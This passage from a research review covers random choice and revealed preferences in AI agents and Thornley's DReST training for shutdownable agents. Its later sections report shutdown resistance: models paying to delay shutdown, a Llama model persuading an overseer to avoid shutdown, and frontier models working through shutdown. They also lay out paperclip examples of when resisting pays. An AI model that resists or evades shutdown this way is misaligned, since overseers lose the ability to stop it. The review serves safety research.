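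Position effects can also look like a hidden preference. Suppose a delegate uses the principal's weights of 6, 3 and 1 but quadruples the weight of whichever option is listed first, and the researcher shuffles the list in every query. The formula then gives an α of 0.89 for a and b, so a researcher might conclude that 11 per cent of choices serve the AI's own ends. For b and c, it gives 1.36, which is impossible. Suleymanov's axioms require every such comparison to give the same α, between zero and one, so checking them would expose the error if the researcher had enough data to measure the difference.

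Decoys are easier to rule out. The mixture satisfies regularity, so it cannot explain a decoy that raises another option's share. It also limits how much an unpopular option can change the odds between two others. A mixture of two logit rules could produce the fifteenfold change implied by the lowest IIA score in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment only if one rule picked the inferior third portfolio at least 93 per cent of the time. Yet every model in that experiment favoured the better portfolio whenever one was better in both respects.

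Several control conditions would help to separate a hidden preference from these other causes:

| Change to the experiment | Result if the delegate mixes two fixed logit rules |
|---|---|
| Give the delegate no principal | IIA holds, and the choices reveal v directly |
| Give it a principal with different tastes | u changes to match and v stays the same |
| Add an option that neither rule would pick | The odds between the others hardly change |
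| Replace c with an equally popular option that resembles b | The odds of a against b stay the same |
| Analyse each list order separately | Every order gives the same α, u and v |

The first control is the most important, and current language models may well fail it. All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment violated IIA when simply asked to choose a portfolio. A researcher could also check the method on a model whose own preference is known, such as the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned to have a chosen risk attitude.

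Even if the delegate mixes two rules, the second may not be a preference of its own. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that people often cannot fully describe their preferences. In its experiment, one AI agent received a person's 13 past choices between lotteries, and another received the person's written instructions. If the second rule disappears when the delegate gets past choices instead of instructions, the instructions probably caused it. *Choice via AI* (2026) models another possible cause, that the AI misreads the menu. Reusens and colleagues also report that language models follow assigned personas inconsistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon, so compliance may depend on whom the delegate serves.

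The model can also miss a real preference. It assumes that the delegate switches between two rules, but a delegate might compromise on every choice. If it averaged the principal's scores with its own in the three-option example, its weights would be 2.45, 3 and 2.45. These weights are the same on every menu, so its choices would obey IIA, and the formula would give a compliance of zero even though the delegate counted the principal's scores as much as its own. The policy formula for RLHF is a similar compromise between the reference model and the reward, so compromise may be at least as likely as switching.

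Suleymanov illustrates the method with invented probabilities only, so the paper gives no estimate of any real AI's compliance.

### Diagnoses and the costs behind them

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model's decisions reflect the costs it says errors should have, and whether it adopts different costs when told to. The models were GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. Each case described a patient, and the model had to judge whether the patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or, for crying infants, colic.

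For each case, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate query, they asked whether it could make a decision and what it would decide. If the model said it could not, they counted that as deferring. Without the probabilities, they could not tell whether a model called a patient healthy because it rated the disease unlikely or because it put little weight on missing it.

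They then fitted a logit model to the decisions, with minus the expected cost of each decision as its score. If p is the stated probability of disease, the expected costs are

- (1 − p) × F for diagnosing the disease, where F is the cost of a false positive
- p × N for ruling it out, where N is the cost of a missed case
- D for deferring.

As with any logit model, the choices determine only the ratios N/F and D/F. When the researchers added noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10 per cent, the median cost ratios changed by no more than 2.5 per cent.

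The researchers also asked each model what the costs should be. The table shows how often each model made the decision with the lowest expected cost.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, true probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, after instructions about costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
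| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

For three of the four models, the fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the stated costs do. The stated costs typically put far more weight on missing a disease, relative to a false positive, than the decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own goals poorly.

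However, the comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they had used to fit them. In some tasks the models also deferred almost every time, so a rule that always predicted deferral would score well too. Another problem is that the researchers asked the models what the costs should be in a clinical support system, so a model could answer sincerely and still decide by different costs.

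*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between models' stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on how researchers elicit them. When models could abstain from the choices used to reveal their preferences, they stayed neutral so often that the correlation fell to nearly zero or below. Putting a model's stated preferences in its system prompt did not reliably bring its choices closer to them.

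Yamin and colleagues next put specific costs in the prompt and fitted the costs again. The fitted cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1's ratios were the most likely to move the wrong way. Those of GPT-5 with high reasoning were the most likely to land close to the target, and Llama 4 Scout's were the most likely to overshoot it.

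The researchers predicted how much the instruction would improve a model's decisions by assuming that the model adopted the costs in the prompt and kept its beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers instead used the costs fitted after the instruction, but those costs were estimated from the same decisions they were predicting.

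Supplying the true probability of disease should have changed only the models' beliefs. Predictions based on that assumption correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. Refitting the costs raised the correlation to 0.75. The models deferred less often when the prompt contained a probability, as if deferring had become more costly. But the prompt asked whether the model "can" make a decision, so the models may have deferred less simply because they had more information. Either way, a cost ratio fitted under one prompt may not hold under another, even for the same patients.

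When a model moves only part of the way to the target, a single set of fitted costs cannot show whether it is compromising between its own costs and the principal's or switching between them. Every case offered the same three decisions, so the study also cannot test whether the odds change from one menu to another. But the probability of disease varied between cases, which could distinguish the two explanations. For example, ignoring deferral, a model's own costs might treat both errors equally, so that it diagnoses disease when the probability is above 50 per cent, while the principal says that a missed case is four times as costly as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 20 per cent. A model that compromised on a ratio of two would diagnose disease in nearly everyone above 33 per cent and nearly no one below, whereas a model that complied half the time would diagnose it in about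 half of patients throughout the range from 20 to 50 per cent.

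## Random choice over time, and agents trained to choose at random

A delegate that switches between two sets of preferences may do well on any single choice and still lose money over a series of them. Suppose it holds one of two options, x and y, and a trader keeps offering to swap that option for the other for one cent. At each offer, the delegate randomly draws a new preference, with equal chances of favouring x or y, and it pays to swap whenever it prefers the option it doesn't hold. It therefore loses half a cent per offer on average. After a thousand offers, it has paid about $5 and holds an option it could have had at the start.

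Uneven odds reduce the loss only slightly. In the long run, an agent that favours x in 70 per cent of draws holds x 70 per cent of the time and pays 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 cents per offer. The loss stops only if the agent draws once and keeps the result for the whole series. It then swaps at most once, so it never pays more than a cent.

Whether the payments are wasted depends on how much the agent benefits from each option before the next offer. A diner who pays a little each evening to switch from fish to meat gets the dinner they want that evening. An investor who pays every minute to change portfolios gets almost nothing, because a portfolio earns almost nothing in a minute. An agent that knew it would redraw before using the option would know that its current draw doesn't predict what it will want later, so it would not pay.

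### How long a draw lasts

Dynamic random utility models describe how tastes carry over from one choice to the next. In a simple version, the agent redraws its ordering before each offer with probability r and otherwise keeps the last one. If x and y are equally likely to rank higher in each new draw, the agent loses r/2 cents per offer on average after the first.

| Probability r of a new draw | Average loss over 1,000 offers | Chance of favouring the same option at the next offer |
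|---|---|---|
| 1 | About $5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | About 50 cents | 95% |
| 0.01 | About 5 cents | 99.5% |
| 0 | At most 1 cent | 100% |

In every row, the agent favours x half the time across many series, so we can't infer r from overall frequencies, but we can infer it from the order of the choices, as researchers did in the true-and-error experiments on people.

How long tastes persist also determines how much an agent should pay to keep its options open. Suppose tomorrow's favourite will be worth $10 and the other option nothing. If tastes are momentary, an agent that books today gets the favourite only half the time, so it should pay up to $5 to wait. If today's draw will still hold tomorrow, it should pay nothing.

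How long a draw lasts in a language model depends largely on how people run it. The sampler in effect adds fresh noise at every token, so a model that answers separate queries with a single letter redraws each time. If the model reasons first, an opening remark about risk stays in its context and can influence every later choice in the same answer. In a conversation, earlier choices also stay in the context, and the model may repeat them. A trader who opened a new conversation for each offer might therefore repeatedly take money from a model that would pay only once in a single conversation.

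The watch and portfolio experiments sent each menu as a separate query, so they did not measure how long a random draw persists. An experimenter could measure this by making the same series of offers within one conversation and across many, telling the model each time which option it holds. Persistence matters for software agents that manage an account by starting a new run every hour. If each run can read a note of the previous run's choice and the reason for it, the draw may last much longer without changing the model's weights.

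### What a money pump proves

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, and some use money pumps to argue that a rational agent must have a complete and transitive ordering. The argument does not prove this for an agent that chooses at random. Such an agent loses money because it redraws its preferences, acts on each draw as if it were permanent, and keeps receiving offers. Changing any one of these stops the loss, and only changing the first requires a fixed ordering.

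*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) relies on one such change, which philosophers call resolute choice, where the agent makes a plan and sticks to it. A random chooser might plan to draw once, swap if the draw selects swapping, and refuse every later offer. Some runs would end with x and others with y, but no run would cost more than a cent. The agent's policy (its rule for the whole series) is then coherent even though its choices vary from run to run.

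Some philosophers object that a rational agent's preference between two options should not depend on what it did in the past. Thornley replies that the objection hardly matters to someone designing an agent, who only needs to know whether the agent can stick to a plan. That seems right, but the agent must also remember the plan. A language model that loses its context between offers cannot be resolute unless its developers store the plan somewhere.

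### Ties that survive an improvement

Thornley also treats random choice as a sign that an agent lacks a preference. He defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. This definition is much coarser than Davidson and Marschak's, since an agent that picks X 99 per cent of the time counts as having no preference.

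An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option makes the agent prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, at least some improvements still leave it without a preference. Thornley's example is a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent this, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mints, and mint with chips has more utility than plain mint. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

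The sweetening test checks whether a tie survives a small improvement to one option. In single-scale models it cannot, so these models cannot describe Savage's child, who is torn between a pony and a bicycle whether or not the bicycle has a bell.

A mixture of strong, opposed orderings can pass the test. Suppose an agent values X at $100 more than Y in half its draws and Y at $100 more than X in the other half. Adding a dollar to Y doesn't change which option it prefers in any draw, so it still picks each half the time. Mixtures fitted to language models' answers suggest that the models draw from several orderings. If they do, some of their ties may come from such a mixture.

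| Agent | Y plus $1 over X | Y plus $1 over Y | Pays $1 to raise the chance of X from 50 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 100% | 100% | Never |
| Preferential gap | 50% | 100% | Never, on Thornley's assumption |
| Opposed orderings | 50% | 100% | Half the time |

The choices in the first two columns could come from either a gap or opposed orderings. Offering a larger bonus would not show which, because a gap may also close when the bonus is big enough.

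Behaviour within an episode gives better evidence. If the ordering an agent draws lasts across offers, an agent with opposed orderings that has just picked X will keep refusing Y plus a dollar, while an agent with a gap may accept it at the next offer. This comparison fails if the first agent redraws at every offer or the second sticks to a plan.

In the last column's test, the agent faces an even chance of X or Y and can pay to make X more likely. When its draw favours X by $100, raising the chance of X from 50 to 90 per cent is worth $40 to it, so it pays. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between the outcomes would not pay. Someone happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley's claim is an extra assumption about how the agent treats risk, since the definition of a gap does not imply it.

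Incomplete preferences also matter when an AI learns from people. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a person forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently at different times and so appear irrational. A reward model that assumes complete preferences will treat these reversals as noise, which is another reason to let annotators decline to choose.

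### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley wants to use missing preferences to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with a complete ordering will usually care whether it stays on, because staying on usually leads to outcomes it ranks higher or lower than those of being shut down. If it ranks them higher, it has a reason to resist. Making it exactly indifferent would not help for long, since any small change in what it could achieve would give it a preference again.

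He proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent from its start to its shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-hour trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any ten-hour trajectory and any twenty-hour one, however good or bad they are.

An agent that chooses at random between lengths might seem likely to choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley replies that outside training, no action makes any length certain or impossible. Both allowing and resisting shutdown lead to lotteries over the same lengths, and between such lotteries the agent can have preferences. His argument has four steps:

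1. The agent lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Under some further conditions on its preferences, it also lacks one between lotteries that have no length in common.
2. An agent that lacks a preference between outcomes will not pay to make one of them more likely.
3. The agent will therefore not pay to shift probability from one length to another.
4. Resisting shutdown almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals, so the agent will not resist.

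In Thornley's example, an agent wants only to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of an early shutdown with 1 paperclip and a 10 per cent chance of a later one with 3. If it resists, it has a 10 per cent chance of the early shutdown with none and a 90 per cent chance of the later one with 2. Resisting gives more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser would resist. But whether shutdown comes early or late, resisting gives one fewer paperclip, so Thornley's agent allows shutdown.

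An agent with opposed orderings would behave differently. Suppose it values a long trajectory at 100 extra paperclips in half its draws, and a short one at 100 extra in the other half. Like Thornley's agent, it would choose each length half the time when both are guaranteed. But in the draws that favour a long trajectory, resisting shutdown is worth 91.8 and allowing it only 11.2, so the agent would resist half the time. Choosing evenly between guaranteed lengths is therefore not enough to make an agent safe to shut down.

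### Rewarding an even spread of lengths

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent little reason to randomise. When the agent can always tell what situation it is in, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, make randomising optimal by hiding the agent's earlier choices from it and rewarding it for varying them. They call the method Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. It works as follows:

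1. The agent plays the same small game many times, with no memory of earlier rounds.
2. In each round, the trainer divides the value c of the coins the agent collects by m, the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length.
3. The trainer multiplies the result by a factor that falls each time the agent repeats a length.
4. The agent learns to maximise the total over all the rounds.

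In round i, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long one in all of the first four rounds. In round five, a perfect long trajectory earns 0.81 and a perfect short one earns 1.23.

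Over 32 rounds, an agent that always chose the same length and collected every available coin would earn a total reward of 15.9. One that chose each length with probability one half would earn 32.7 on average. An agent that remembered earlier rounds could earn slightly more, 32.9, by alternating between lengths, so the trainer must hide those rounds from it. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected total chooses evenly between lengths and does as well as possible at each one.

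They measure these two properties separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the trajectory length L:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l).

With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l),

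where C is the value of the coins collected and the maximum is over all policies. An agent that picks the short trajectory and takes the best coin within reach gets full marks, even if a longer trajectory would have led to a better coin.

### Results in gridworlds and language models

In one of Thornley and colleagues' games, an agent moved around a small grid containing coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The game ended after four moves, unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they did not. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

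Dividing by m requires knowing the best possible result at each length, which a trainer may not know outside a toy game. The researchers therefore left out the division in another grid, where one coin was worth 1 and the other between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, the value for a split of about 89 to 11, as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

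These agents learned a separate table of moves for each grid, so their results could not show whether the behaviour carries over to new grids. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
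| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

An agent that split its choices about 79 to 21 in every grid would score 0.75 on Neutrality. The DReST agents also scored higher on Usefulness, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

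A later version of the study, *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, applies the method to two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. In training, the models chose between good and bad options of two lengths. The researchers then tested them on new tasks of the same kind and on 500 prompts unlike any in training. In these prompts, as in the paperclip example, the model could accept a lower score at each length to make a later shutdown more likely, which raised its expected score.

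| Measure | Qwen3 8B, before and after | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long trajectory over a short one | 0.995, 0.487 | 0.789, 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620, 0.297 | 0.418, 0.227 |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4%, 0.6% | 53.0%, 0% |

A model with opposed orderings, which strongly preferred a long trajectory in half its draws and a short one in the other half, would pay about half the time. Both models paid much less often, so the training probably did more than give them opposed orderings. An earlier experiment by Cullen and colleagues on a smaller Llama model was less encouraging. After DReST training, the model influenced a human overseer to avoid shutdown 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent after ordinary training. The DReST rate is close to what opposed orderings,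 or a coin toss, would produce.

Control prompts suggest that the two larger models learned different things. Qwen tended to delay shutdown when this improved its score at every length, was nearly evenly split when this left the score unchanged, and tended not to delay when this lowered the score. Thornley's theory predicts this pattern. Llama was reluctant to delay shutdown even when this improved its score at every length, so it may instead have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown.

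Even Qwen would still pay on about three in ten prompts if it sampled its answers at temperature 1, though on fewer than one in a hundred if it always gave its most likely answer. The comparison was with the original models rather than with models trained on the same prompts with an ordinary reward, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself.

### What neutrality costs

The sharpest criticism comes from Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He compares Thornley's agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying tax, they would be better off with the money. That person ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does its best at each length but ignores its power to change the length.

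Thornley had already answered a similar objection. Such reasoning fails for the taxpayer because they prefer paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. His agent doesn't prefer the longer trajectory with 2 paperclips to the shorter one with 1, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but its user may well care how long it runs, and the user bears the consequences.

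Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and argues that it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the best coin is worth 1 on a short trajectory and 100 on a long one. An ordinary agent collects 100, while an agent that chooses each length with equal probability collects 50.5 on average. The loss grows without limit as the long trajectory's coin becomes more valuable, but an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths and does its best at each never loses more than half of what it could have collected.

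Outside training the drawback is different, because the agent no longer chooses between options whose lengths are certain. Thornley adds a rule to his theory for this case. The agent sums its utility across the possible lengths and ignores how likely each one is. Suppose there are two possible lengths, short and long, and one action earns the user $1 now, while another earns $3 later if the agent is still running. The first action earns $1 at both lengths, for a sum of 2. The second earns nothing at the short length and $3 at the long one, for a sum of 3. The agent therefore makes the long-term investment, as most users would want if an early shutdown were unlikely.

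But the agent would make the same investment even if an early shutdown were 99 per cent likely, which would make the investment worth 3 cents on average. Developers can choose how much weight each length gets during training, but the weights cannot then respond to new information about the risk. The agent would also neglect tasks that require it to keep itself running. For example, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a delivery robot would not go out of its way to recharge.

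Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept working through a shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models with clearer instructions. These results come from 2025 models doing harmless tasks, so they are weak evidence about how more capable agents would behave when the stakes are high. Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about people would take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing would do harm. Thornley intends his proposal for agents that do not care about people despite their training, so he and Thorstad disagree mainly about how likely training is to fail in this way.

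The argument against resistance also has a gap, which Thornley acknowledges. An agent might take surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power, and so expect 10 paperclips if it resists and survives, but 3 if it allows shutdown and happens to survive. Resisting is then better at the longer length, and under the extended rule the agent would resist, because the sum is 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, and so seldom succeed, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

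Benavoli and colleagues propose a different remedy that involves no random choice. They would give obedience to a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other goal. Such an agent could still value staying on when nobody has told it to shut down, so it could recharge its battery. But it would have to recognise every way of evading an instruction, including subtle ones such as persuading the user not to give it. DReST requires less from the trainer, who only has to record how long each trajectory lasted.
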